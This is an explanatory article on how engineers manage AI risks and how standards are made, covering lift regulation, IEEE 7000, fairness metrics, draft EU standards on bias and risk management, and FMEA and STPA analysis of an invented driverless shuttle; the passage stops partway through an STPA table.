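# How engineers manage the risks of advanced AI, and how standards for safe AI design are made

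## What engineering standards, certificates and codes are, and why AI is hard for them

Engineering risk management means finding out how a machine, plant or program could hurt people, and reducing that danger to a level society will accept. Engineers have done this for steam boilers, lifts, aircraft and medical devices, and have recorded much of what they learned in standards. A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets requirements or guidance for a product, process or organisation. Laws, certificates and professional codes of ethics work alongside standards and often rely on them. Committees have been writing standards for artificial intelligence (AI) since 2018, but several practices that work well for lifts are poorly suited to software that learns from data.

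### Harm, hazard and risk

The usual definitions of harm, hazard and risk come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that two international standards bodies wrote for people who draft safety standards. Harm is injury to people or damage to their health, to property or the environment. A hazard is a possible source of harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. The likelihood depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how often something goes wrong, and how far people can avoid or limit the harm once it does.

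The drop below a lift car is a hazard even when nothing is wrong. If the ropes snapped and nothing caught the car, the passengers would probably die, but ropes almost never snap. People trip fairly often when a car stops slightly above the landing, but usually without serious injury. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Lifts Directive 2014/33/EU* (2026) reports that, in manufacturers' data for 2021 and 2022, the most common problems for lift users were bad levelling and faulty doors. An engineer has to deal with both the rare, deadly event and the common, mild one, and the safeguards for the two have little in common.

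Some risk, which engineers call residual risk, always remains after safeguards are in place. For this reason, ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. They advise drafters to avoid the word "safe" where they can, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because readers take "safe" as a promise that nothing can go wrong. People have to decide the tolerable level, since a laboratory can't measure it, and they have to decide it again when better technology makes a lower risk affordable.

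### One lift, six kinds of rule

A principle is a statement of what people value, such as that nobody should be harmed by riding in a lift. Everyone agrees with that, but an inspector can't test a lift against it. A requirement is a statement that an inspector can check. For example, a lift car held up by ropes must have at least two, independent of each other and each with its own anchorage. A separate device must be able to stop a falling car at its full load and highest expected speed, without braking hard enough to injure the people inside.

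Both of those requirements come from a European Union law, *Directive 2014/33/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), or the Lifts Directive for short. A law binds manufacturers and installers whether or not they agree with it. It can also be very brief, as in the directive's point on free fall, which is four sentences long.

A standard supplies the detail. ISO's *Lifts for the transport of persons and goods* (2026) has about sixteen pages on free fall, excessive speed and unintended movement of the car, and a separate chapter on the examinations and tests that verify the safeguards. The wording follows fixed conventions, such as using "shall" to express a requirement, according to guidance on an earlier pair of lift standards from CEN (2014), a European standards body. Countries often adopt the same text under their own label. The British edition, BSI's *Lifts for the transport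 of persons and goods* (2026), is identical to the international one.

Following a standard is normally voluntary, so a lift maker may choose another technical solution if it meets the law. European standards bodies write some standards, called harmonised standards, at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. According to the Commission's page about lifts, once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, a product that follows it counts as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers. Lawyers call this presumption of conformity, and it gives manufacturers a strong reason to follow the standard. Fourteen cited standards supported the Lifts Directive in January 2026.

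A certificate is a written statement by an independent body that a product, organisation or person meets a standard. For lifts, the independent body is a notified body, which an EU country has designated to assess certain products. To assess a safety component such as the free-fall device, the notified body studies the maker's drawings, calculations and risk analysis, and examines and tests a specimen. It then issues a certificate or refuses with detailed reasons. This certificate confirms that the design satisfies the law itself, which the notified body usually judges using the harmonised standards. Conformity assessment is the broader term for checking that a product meets specified requirements, whether the maker or an outsider does it.

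The sixth kind of rule, a code of ethics, applies to a person. It is a professional body's statement of the duties its members accept. Suppose an engineer learns that nobody ever tested the lift's free-fall device in a new building, although the certificate is in order, and the owner wants to open on Monday. A code that puts public safety ahead of the employer's wishes gives the engineer a reason to act that the paperwork does not. This situation is plausible, since the European Commission found that notified bodies in several sectors, including lifts, had issued misleading or fraudulent certificates.

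This system has a good record for lifts, though the evidence is thin. According to the European Commission, deaths and severe accidents have fallen significantly since the EU adopted its lift rules, even as the number of lifts has grown. The people it consulted credited better technology and regular maintenance as well as stricter standards. Minor accidents among users have risen. There are no official statistics on lift accidents, so these figures come from the manufacturers' association. EU product safety law requires manufacturers to report accidents, but the firms that install lifts rarely hear of them.

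### Who writes the documents

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), founded in 1947, brings together experts from more than 170 countries to write voluntary standards on almost every kind of product and process. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) does the same for electrical and electronic technology. Their joint committee for AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42 for short), writes AI standards and advises other committees whose products contain AI. ISO credits it with 58 standards, and many other committees, including ISO's committee for lifts, have access to its documents. A bookseller's catalogue, iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, lists documents on terminology, data quality, testing, risk management, and requirements for an AI management system, which means an organisation's policies, roles, procedures and records for developing or using AI responsibly.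 The document on AI and functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly, is one of several technical reports, which describe a subject without setting requirements.

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, write standards for Europe. According to CEN-CENELEC, their joint AI committee, JTC 21, adopts international standards, including those of SC 42, and writes European ones that support EU law. The main such law is the AI Act of 2024. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard supporting the Act in July 2026. It covers quality management in companies that provide AI systems. The Official Journal cited the standard in October, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert.

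The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, develops measurement methods and publishes voluntary guidance. Its AI Risk Management Framework lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI, including validity, security, explainability and fairness. NIST has since added a supplement on generative AI and, in April 2026, a concept note on critical infrastructure, according to *International Standards on AI*, an overview from OIML, the international body for legal metrology.

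The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional society that also writes standards, including those behind Wi-Fi and a series on ethical questions in system design. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a society for computing professionals and maintains a code of ethics for them. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) represents licensed engineers in the United States. Their first duty under its code is to hold the safety, health and welfare of the public paramount.

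### From boiler explosions to AI committees

Most safety rules were written after an accident. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state passed boiler laws, and within ten years the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published the first edition of its boiler code. Software later caused disasters too. Between 1985 and 1987 a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses to at least six patients. Its designers relied on software for protections that earlier models had built into the hardware.

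AI took a somewhat different path, with statements of principle coming early. From about 2016, companies, governments and research groups published many lists of AI principles. A conference of AI researchers produced the Asilomar principles in 2017, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed an intergovernmental set in 2019. The standards committees started in the same years. One of them, SC 42, was proposed in 2017 and first met in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

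A month before that meeting, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the software had kept changing its classification of her, and that its designers had not allowed for pedestrians away from a crossing. There were accidents to learn from, but far fewer than the boiler code drew on after decades of burst boilers.

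### Five properties that strain engineering practice

The difficulty starts with learned components, which are parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from written rules. During training, a program adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the component's outputs match the examples in the data well enough. For example, a driverless shuttle that must brake for pedestrians could use a learned component to locate them in camera images.

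Nobody can write a complete specification for a learned component that detects pedestrians. The lift's free-fall device has a nearly complete one, which sets the load, the speed and the limit on deceleration. A similar list of what pedestrians look like to a camera would have to include a child in a dinosaur costume and a man carrying a mattress. Designers use a learned component because they cannot write the rule, so training examples take the place of the specification, and those examples are always incomplete. The standards committee SC 42 ran into this problem early. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, at its Tokyo meeting in October 2019 the committee asked its working groups to study how to express requirements and acceptance criteria for AI systems.

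Reviewers also cannot check the behaviour of a learned component line by line. In conventional software, a reviewer can read the instruction that triggers the brake above a set speed, trace it to a requirement, and confirm that a test has exercised it. The code of a neural network, the most common kind of learned component, is a short stretch of repetitive arithmetic. Processing a single image can run every line of it, but the reviewer would still know almost nothing about how the network will handle the next image. The learned behaviour is in the weights, which researchers can so far only partly interpret. Mathematical proof helps within limits. One of the SC 42 standards in iTeh Standards' catalogue covers formal methods for proving that a neural network is robust, for example that small changes to an image will not alter its answer. Such a proof does not show that the answer for the original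 image was correct.

The third difficulty is that performance depends on the data and the setting. As an invented example, suppose the shuttle's component misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 by day and 20 in 1,000 at dusk. If 95% of the test cases are daytime ones, the measured miss rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20, or about 2 in 1,000. On a commuter route where half of the encounters happen at dusk, the same component's miss rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 20, or 10.5 in 1,000, which is more than five times as high. A test result of this kind therefore means little without a description of where and when it applies.

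AI systems also change after release. The procedure for a lift's safety component relies on a notified body examining one specimen and every later copy matching it. Developers retrain learned components and release new versions, and retraining can shift all the weights, so a fix for dusk may make the daytime results worse without anyone noticing. When ordinary software is updated, a reviewer can usually see which part has changed. Product law already has trouble with simpler cases. The European Commission concluded that regulators can no longer assume a product will remain safe once it is on the market. It also found the term "substantial modification", which decides when a lift needs a fresh assessment, so loose that companies could argue their way around it. Adding a floor to the lift's route clearly counts, but it is much harder to say whether retraining a model would. The question may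 arise for lifts themselves, since the EU's new machinery rules include requirements on "self-evolving behaviour" that apply to them.

General-purpose models add a fifth property, the lack of a single intended use. The same model may draft a contract and answer a question about chest pain. The ISO/IEC risk procedure starts with identifying the likely users, and then the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The later steps are to list hazards, estimate the risk, and reduce it until it is tolerable. When millions of people use a model for whatever they like, the first two steps have no clear stopping point, which leaves little basis for the later ones. EU lawmakers responded by writing separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) summarises the law as basing the rules for AI systems on the risks they pose and the rules for general-purpose models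 on their capabilities.

Engineers and regulators have faced most of these difficulties before in other forms. Nobody can fully specify a human bus driver or inspect the driver's brain, so licensing authorities rely on a driving test, a clean record and limits on working hours. Regulators approve medicines based on trials, sometimes before anyone understands how the drug works. Similar evidence is possible for AI, but all the shuttles in a self-driving fleet run the same weights, so they can all make the same mistake at once, while a bad human driver affects only one bus.

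The following sections take the work on such a system in its natural order. Engineers turn an ethical principle into a requirement that they can test. They find the hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable, design safeguards around the learned component, test the whole system and argue that it is safe. General-purpose models and frontier models (those at or near the highest capability available at the time) need their own version of these steps. Committees then write what engineers have learned into standards and vote on them, and some of these standards gain legal effect. Certifiers check organisations and products, and individual engineers answer to their codes of ethics and, in some fields, to a licensing board. Finally, researchers try to find out whether any of this changes what engineers do.

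## Turning an ethical principle into a requirement that can be tested

A company that buys software to screen job applications usually wants it to be fair. Programmers can't build in fairness, and testers can't measure it, until someone specifies which people it concerns, what to measure and what limit to meet. Committees did most of this work for lifts long ago, but for values such as fairness or privacy, the team that builds a system often has to do it from scratch. In 2021 IEEE published a procedure for doing this.

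### The IEEE 7000 procedure

IEEE 7000-2021 is a voluntary process standard. An organisation that follows it identifies the values its product affects, ranks them and traces them into the design. The international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Standard model process for addressing ethical concerns during system design* (2022), applies to products and services of every kind, including AI systems. According to its abstract, it gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for values such as fairness and privacy, which is a large gap for a hiring tool.

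Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) explain the steps in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*. They call the method value-based engineering. Both helped write the standard, Sarah Spiekermann as vice-chair of its working group. The hiring tool in the example below is invented.

The team starts by describing the system and its setting. For the hiring tool, the description would cover the job, the recruiters who see the scores, the applicants, who never see them, and any outside firm that supplies data or software. Suppliers matter because their software can violate a value that the team protects in its own code. Spiekermann and Winkler warn that a company may have to drop suppliers that refuse access to their systems.

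Next, the team and representatives of the people affected discuss three questions, each drawn from a school of moral philosophy. The utilitarian question is about the good and bad effects the system would have if many people used it. The virtue ethics question is about the system's long-term effect on people's character. For example, someone might worry that recruiters will stop exercising judgment. For the duty ethics question, team members name the principles they consider important enough to preserve in society. Where the local culture has another ethical tradition, the standard encourages a fourth question based on it. A specialist called a Value Lead guides the discussion, but everyone else remains responsible for ethics too. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) lists a published European standard on the skills of a similar professional, the AI ethicist.

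The Value Lead is supposed to keep ready-made lists of principles out of this discussion. Spiekermann and Winkler support the rule with a student exercise about an app that tracked older customers inside a fashion shop. Students who had read a list of principles named privacy as the main ethical issue. A control group instead visited the shop, talked to customers, and concluded that helpfulness mattered most, since customers would trade location data for quick service. The exercise is weaker evidence than it looks, because meeting the customers may have influenced the control group more than not reading the list did.

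The team then sorts what people said into clusters. Each has a core value, such as privacy, and several "value qualities", such as informed consent or no unauthorised recording. People rarely mention everything that matters, so the team fills gaps from law and philosophy. Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the clusters against seven criteria, including whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society, whether it uses people merely as a means, and whether the organisation's leaders can personally accept responsibility for the ranking. They also consider existing law, which could move privacy back above helpfulness in the fashion shop.

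Each pair of core value and quality becomes an ethical value requirement, which may be technical or organisational. Spiekermann and Winkler give the example that users must be able to consent easily, based on information that is instantly accessible and that laypeople can understand. They recommend adding measurable thresholds where possible. Some requirements involve no software, such as hiring enough staff to respond when people press the help button in the shop's app.

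The design stage works by risk. For each requirement, engineers list the threats that could stop the system from meeting it, and choose a control for each threat. Where the stakes are high, as with health, or where a regulator demands it, they also estimate the likelihood and the damage and write down the residual risk. A document called the Value Register links all of this in a numbered chain, from the value to the control. The team keeps the register open after release, so that it can start the analysis again if a value fails in use or an unexpected one appears. One chain for the hiring tool might look like this:

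| Link in the chain | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Core value | Fairness to applicants |
| Value quality | Suitable applicants have the same chance of an interview in both groups |
| Ethical value requirement | The share of suitable applicants selected differs by at most 5 percentage points between groups |
| Threat | Past hiring records include few successful people from one group |
| Control | Trained assessors label a new, balanced set of training examples |
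| Test | 1,000 suitable applicants from each group, before every release |

### What the case studies found

Most of the published evidence on IEEE 7000 comes from people who developed or promote it. Across three case studies from Spiekermann's research group, participants identified an average of 16 to 19 values each. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, innovation management students found 54 distinct ways the platform could violate a value and 63 values it could promote. Spiekermann and Winkler report that the method uncovered ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development. But the start-up had already fixed its business purpose, and its managers were reluctant to change it.

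The method seems to have made more of a difference at Yoma, a UNICEF-supported platform for young people in Africa. According to *Digitale Ethik ist ein Weg, wie wir Technologie für die guten Zwecke* (2022), an article in the German engineering newspaper VDI Nachrichten, the project changed from an AI-driven system for identifying talent to a community platform. In an interview with Spiekermann, Yoma's chief technology officer estimated an "80–85% change" in how one designs a system and said they would use the method again.

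The Austrian consultancy msg Plaut held IEEE 7000 workshops while designing business software with an AI assistant for an education company. In IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice*, msg Plaut's head of requirements engineering says the workshops uncovered risks early and built trust with the client's works council, which represents employees.

These cases are decent evidence that the procedure brings up concerns a team would otherwise miss. They are much weaker evidence that the finished products harm fewer people. A list of 54 possible violations may include many that would never have happened, and no one has compared the same product built by two teams, one with the method and one without. An earlier paper, *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020), acknowledges that it is difficult to measure how ethical a system is.

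### Two meanings of fairness that cannot both hold

Suppose the invented team has ranked fairness first and now needs a way to measure it. In each of two groups of applicants, the hiring tool selects 80% of suitable applicants (a true positive rate of 0.8) and 20% of unsuitable ones (a false positive rate of 0.2). Half of the first group is suitable, compared with a fifth of the second.

A recruiter might want to know how many of the selected people are suitable. If *p* is the share of a group that is suitable, then:

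share of selected people who are suitable = (0.8 × *p*) / (0.8 × *p* + 0.2 × (1 − *p*))

With 100 applicants in each group, the tool selects 40 suitable and 10 unsuitable people from the first group, and 16 suitable and 16 unsuitable people from the second. The share of selected people who are suitable is therefore 40 / (40 + 10), or 80%, for the first group and 16 / (16 + 16), or 50%, for the second.

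A suitable applicant has an 80% chance of selection in either group, and so has no grounds to complain about the error rates. However, the tool's recommendations are much less reliable for the second group. Recruiters who notice this may start to discount those recommendations, which would harm the 16 people who deserved them.

Adjusting the tool doesn't remove the conflict. To make its recommendations 80% reliable in the second group while still finding 80% of the suitable people, the team would have to cut the false positive rate there to 5%. Unsuitable applicants in the first group would then be four times as likely to be selected as those in the second. The team could instead lower reliability in the first group to 50%, but the tool would then have to select 80% of both suitable and unsuitable applicants in that group, which is no better than chance. In general, if a tool makes some false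 selections and has the same true and false positive rates in both groups, its recommendations can be equally reliable only if the groups have the same share of suitable people. Researchers proved general versions of this result in 2016, during a dispute over software that US courts used to predict reoffending.

A third meaning of fairness is equal selection rates. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) lists the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, among the key measures for auditing hiring tools. In this example, the ratio is 32% divided by 50%, or 0.64. US federal guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. A perfectly accurate tool would have an even lower ratio, 0.4, because it would select 50 people from the first group and 20 from the second.

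Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means*, works through a similar case with applicants in blue or red shoes and concludes that there is no single right answer. The choice depends on the kind of society people want. The arithmetic also depends on someone knowing who is suitable. If that judgment comes from managers who underrated the second group for years, the one-fifth figure is partly a result of discrimination, and equal error rates measured against it would be little evidence of fairness.

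### Whose values, which measure, what limit, who signs

The IEEE procedure reveals this conflict but does not resolve it. Spiekermann and Winkler write that the method ranks core values rather than treating them as trade-offs. Ranking doesn't help when two meanings of the same value conflict, so the team must make several more choices.

The team building a hiring tool has to decide whose view counts. The recruiter, who pays for the tool, cares about reliable recommendations, while a rejected applicant cares about the chance of being overlooked. Rejected applicants are unlikely to attend a workshop unless the team makes an effort to find them. The team also chooses which groups to compare, because a tool can treat women and men equally overall and still do badly for women over 50.

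The best measure of fairness depends on how selection affects people. Being selected for an interview helps the applicant, so the serious error is missing someone suitable, and there is a good case for equal true positive rates across groups. If similar software selected benefit claimants for a fraud investigation, the serious error would be flagging an innocent person, and equal false positive rates would matter more.

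Someone then has to set a limit. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) describes a general lack of scientific consensus on acceptable thresholds, error rates and trade-offs. The table's limit of 5 percentage points is therefore a judgment, and it means little without a sample size. In the example of 200 applicants, only 50 people in one group and 20 in the other are suitable, so the margin of error on the gap between the two true positive rates is about ±21 points at 95% confidence. With 1,000 suitable people in each group, it falls to about ±3.5 points.

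Finally, a named manager should sign off on the choice of measure. A data scientist can pick one from a software library without anyone noticing that it was a decision. The manager should have the authority to stop the release and should have seen the results on the measures the team rejected.

### The European draft standard on bias

European committees are now writing these choices into a draft standard, prEN 18283. It would support Article 10 of the AI Act, which covers data and bias in systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit and education. The draft opened for public comment in October 2026. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the draft covers fairness measures and how to test for and remove bias, and a companion standard on datasets relies on it.

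According to Napolitano, the draft acknowledges that a provider (the company that develops the system) cannot optimise all bias measures at once. The provider must identify the groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each risk, it chooses a measure, justifies it, and sets the tolerance for error before testing. The provider records all of this in a "bias profile" in the technical documentation.

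A system passes only if the tests show that it is acceptable, so sample size matters a great deal for the hiring tool. With 1,000 suitable people per group and a limit of 5 points, the measured gap would have to be below about 1.5 points for the company to be confident that the true gap is within the limit. A company that tested only the 200 applicants could not pass at all. Testing is mandatory for the data and the system's output but only recommended for real-world outcomes, so a provider could pass without checking whom employers eventually hire.

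The provider sets the tolerance under this draft. India's telecoms standards agency instead sets thresholds for unfair bias in its fairness standard, according to *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025). That standard covers only data in tables and systems trained on labelled examples. A fixed threshold is easier to enforce and harder to game, but one that suits loan applications may be wrong for medical triage.

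To compare error rates between ethnic groups, a tester needs to know people's ethnicity, which is sensitive personal data. The AI Act lets providers process such data to correct bias, under conditions that include strict necessity. James Davenport, who leads the working group, explained in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* why the drafts of mid-2025 did not standardise this permission. The permission was not a requirement, the committee had little earlier work or specific expertise to draw on, and it was unclear how anyone could standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary".

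### How translation goes wrong

The most common mistake is to replace the value with a measurable proxy. Facebook's system for delivering job advertisements is an example. Napolitano describes an investigation in which the campaign group Global Witness placed advertisements in France without targeting either sex. Women made up 93% of the people who saw the one for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw the one for mechanics. Facebook's owner, Meta, replied that its algorithms aim to reach the people most interested. Predicted interest is easy to measure, but it reproduces the existing division of jobs between women and men, and the Dutch and French equality authorities both found the system discriminatory. A reviewer can catch this kind of error by asking how the measured number could improve while the people affected became worse off, and then testing for that.

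Other sentences are worded as requirements but have no test, such as "The system shall treat applicants with respect." The reviewer should try to write down a result that would make the system fail. If the reviewer can't, the sentence is still a principle and the team has more work to do. The team might replace it with a rule that every rejected applicant receives the main reason within five days and can ask a person to review the decision. This rule captures only part of respect, and the team should note that in the register.

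The hardest failure to spot is a conflict that someone has settled without saying so. A test report on the hiring tool could truthfully list a true positive rate of 80% in both groups and nothing more. A reviewer who knows the formula would ask for the share of suitable people in each group and work out the 80% and 50%. The reviewer would then look for a dated record of who accepted the difference and why. Dates also help when checking thresholds. If a tolerance of 7 points first appears in the file a day after a test found a gap of 6.8, the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence.

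### Can values be engineered at all?

Defenders of value-based engineering point out that designers build values into products whether or not they discuss them. Spiekermann and Winkler compare how two voice assistants responded in 2017 when a user said "I am so sad". The American Alexa wished it had arms to give a cuddle, while its Russian counterpart from Yandex replied that nobody had said life was fun. The first answer promotes compassion and the second toughness, and millions of children may grow up hearing such answers. Defenders therefore prefer a flawed procedure with a written record to letting values be set by accident. Spiekermann and Winkler also quote the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt's complaint that translating values into practice, the truly difficult part of ethics, keeps being "kicked down the road".

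Critics reply that measurement can make a political choice look like a technical one. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the European standards bodies, discusses the limits of standardisation in terms of feasibility, legitimacy and fundamental rights. The US agency NIST said in a presentation at a 2022 CEN-CENELEC meeting that mathematical approaches alone miss the context of a decision, the procedure behind it and people's ability to contest it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) draws on a European research project to argue for moving beyond fairness measures towards transparency and accountability.

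The scope of prEN 18283 gives the critics some support. In DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), the German listing of the draft, the scope includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) also describes the subject as bias that the provider or deployer did not intend. A company's own specification therefore helps determine what counts as a defect. If Meta specified that its system should show advertisements to the people most likely to click, the gap between women and men could count as intended. Discrimination law would still apply, as Meta found in France, but only after someone outside the company had looked for discrimination.

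Still, the critics' argument doesn't remove the need to measure. The hiring tool will have some true positive rate in each group even if nobody calculates it, and an applicant can hardly contest a pattern that no one has measured. Their case is stronger on who chooses the measure and who can see that choice. Under the draft, only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile, and most providers of high-risk systems in fields such as hiring and credit assess their own products. Napolitano objects that people have no right to learn in advance which meaning of fairness a provider chose. Karen Yeung, a law professor, and her co-author Shaw argue in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* that the European Commission should preside over standards for digital products that cause significant political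 disagreement, because well-resourced companies can shape the committees' texts to suit themselves.

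## Finding hazards and deciding how much risk is acceptable

A system can meet all its requirements and still hurt someone. Engineers therefore look for ways this could happen and decide how much risk is acceptable.

Suppose a town replaces a bus line with driverless electric shuttles. Each carries up to twelve passengers, some standing, between the railway station and the hospital at no more than 25 km/h. A learned component locates possible pedestrians in the camera images and gives each a score from 0 to 1. Conventional software on the driving computer applies the brakes if something in the shuttle's path scores above a set threshold. A remote operator watches several shuttles on video and can stop a moving one or tell a waiting one to proceed. The shuttle is invented, and its numbers are illustrative.

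### The risk management loop

Risk management is a loop of five tasks. The shuttle's engineers identify a hazard, such as the shuttle continuing to move towards a person in its path. They estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and evaluate that risk against a limit they set in advance. If the risk is too high, they control it with a safeguard. Once the shuttles are running, they monitor them to check whether the estimate was right. Then they start again, because safeguards can create new hazards and passengers do things nobody predicted.

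Three documents describe this loop for AI. They differ mainly in whose losses count and in how much they demand.

ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, adapts ISO 31000, ISO's general guidance on risk management, to AI. It defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, usually those of the organisation using the document. A shuttle company could therefore list an injured pedestrian alongside a lost contract as risks to its objectives. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), explains that this falls short of what the AI Act needs, because the Act protects individuals and because a document that contains only guidance cannot give presumption of conformity. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) nevertheless matches tasks in the Act's article on risk management to clauses of ISO/IEC 23894,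 which is a reasonable stopgap until a European standard is ready.

The US agency NIST also published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (set policy and assign responsibility), map (describe the system's setting and possible effects), measure, and manage (decide which risks to deal with, and how). The framework covers harm to people, organisations and ecosystems, and each organisation chooses its own tolerance for risk. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) objects that the four functions describe what an organisation does rather than how its system behaves. A shuttle company could carry out all four and still run a detector that performs badly at dusk, because the framework sets no minimum performance for the detector.

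The draft European standard prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), follows the product safety tradition. It sets requirements for providers of AI systems and excludes risks to the organisation itself, so the shuttle company would have to take the lost contract off its list.

### What prEN 18228 would require

As in the older ISO/IEC procedure, a provider starts with the system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The purpose includes anything promised in the sales material, so if the shuttle company's brochure shows a child travelling alone, the engineers have to analyse that use. Misuse could include fifteen people squeezing into a shuttle built for twelve. The engineers then trace how each hazard could lead to harm. For example, the hazard might be the moving vehicle, the scenario a low sun that hides a pedestrian from the camera, the hazardous situation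 a person standing in the shuttle's path, and the harm a broken leg.

After estimating and evaluating each risk, the provider adds safeguards in a set order of preference and evaluates the risk that remains. It must also judge the overall residual risk, since twenty risks that are acceptable individually may be unacceptable together. The provider keeps the records in a risk management file and continues collecting information after the system is on the market.

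The extract in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* shows that the draft adds interference with fundamental rights to the usual definition of harm, and counts damage to property or the environment only if it can affect people's health or rights. Interference counts as harm even if it causes no other loss. If the shuttle company used its camera footage to follow a passenger's movements without consent, it would interfere with the right to privacy even if the passenger never found out. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the Commission's research centre concluded that no other EU product standard of this kind covers fundamental rights, and that this creates new difficulties for the bodies that assess conformity.

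Some rights do not fit a risk calculation. The draft distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to limit under certain conditions. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that multiplying severity by probability makes a grave but very unlikely violation a low risk, although the Act treats some impacts as unacceptable however unlikely they are. The paper instead reads the Act's "combination" of severity and probability as a weighing of the impact on rights against the system's purpose, with numbers as an aid. An annex to the draft gives guidance on this. In the German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the annex's headings include who is legally obliged to respect a right and how to assess the extent of an interference.

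Like the draft standard on bias, prEN 18228 leaves the acceptable level of risk to the provider, who must set objective criteria for it. But acceptable risk is supposed to reflect society's current values, and a shuttle company with a launch date to meet is a poor judge of those. According to the definitions, consulting affected people is useful when setting the criteria. An assessor could check that the company has criteria and has followed them, but the standard gives no figure to compare them with.

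The standard is still a draft. ETUC reported that the working group finalised the text in December 2025, and the group submitted it for public enquiry in May 2026. The German comment period ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN. iTeh Standards' catalogue lists 30 March 2027 as the expected publication date. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two bodies can skip the last formal vote if the enquiry goes well. Until the Official Journal cites the finished standard, following it gives no presumption of conformity.

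A team can only list harms to people it has thought about. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals and society. The team describes the system, its data and its setting, identifies who is affected, and records the foreseeable benefits and harms for each group. For the shuttle, the assessment might identify blind residents, who find quiet electric vehicles hard to hear. The team then uses these findings in its search for hazards.

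### Working upward from broken parts

The US military described failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in 1949, and manufacturers of cars, aircraft and medical devices still use it. Engineers list the parts of a system, what each part should do, and how it could fail. They trace the effects of each failure up to the whole system and the people around it, and note its likely causes and how it would be noticed. They score each entry, deal with the worst ones, and score those again.

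One entry for the shuttle could be a dirty camera lens. The images are blurred, the learned component fails to detect a pedestrian, the driving computer does not brake, and the shuttle hits the pedestrian. Many teams score each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, how often it occurs, and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores. The lens might score 10 × 5 × 4, or 200. If the shuttle checks the sharpness of its images before every departure, the detection score could fall to 2 and the product to 100.

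Multiplying the scores can mislead. Brakes that stick might score 10 × 2 × 2, or 40, while a door that often jams scores 3 × 7 × 3, or 63. The door then ranks above the brakes, although the brakes should be fixed first. The scores only show order, so a 10 for severity is not necessarily twice as bad as a 5. In 2019 a joint handbook from the American and German car industries replaced the multiplied score with a table of priorities that gives severity the most weight.

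Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works well for lenses, cables and brakes. It is less suited to a machine-learned component, which can miss a pedestrian when no part is broken, often for reasons no one can identify. Because FMEA examines parts one at a time, it also tends to miss accidents in which every part works as intended.

### Working downward from losses

Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) in a 2018 handbook. The method starts from the accident and treats safety as a control problem. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) summarises its four steps.

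The analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the shuttle, the losses are the death or injury of a pedestrian or passenger. One hazard is that the shuttle moves towards a person it can no longer avoid. Another is that it slows so sharply that standing passengers fall. For each hazard, the analysts then write a constraint that rules it out. For the first, the constraint is that the shuttle must always be able to stop before it reaches a person.

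In the second step, engineers draw a diagram of who controls what. The driving computer commands the brakes and receives information from the cameras and wheel sensors. The remote operator commands the driving computer and receives video. The transport company sets the timetable and the operator's workload, and the developer sends software updates. A parts list would leave out most of these links.

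The third step is to go through every command and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA considers four possibilities:

| The brake command | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The computer does not brake for a person in the path |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The computer brakes hard on a clear road while passengers are standing |
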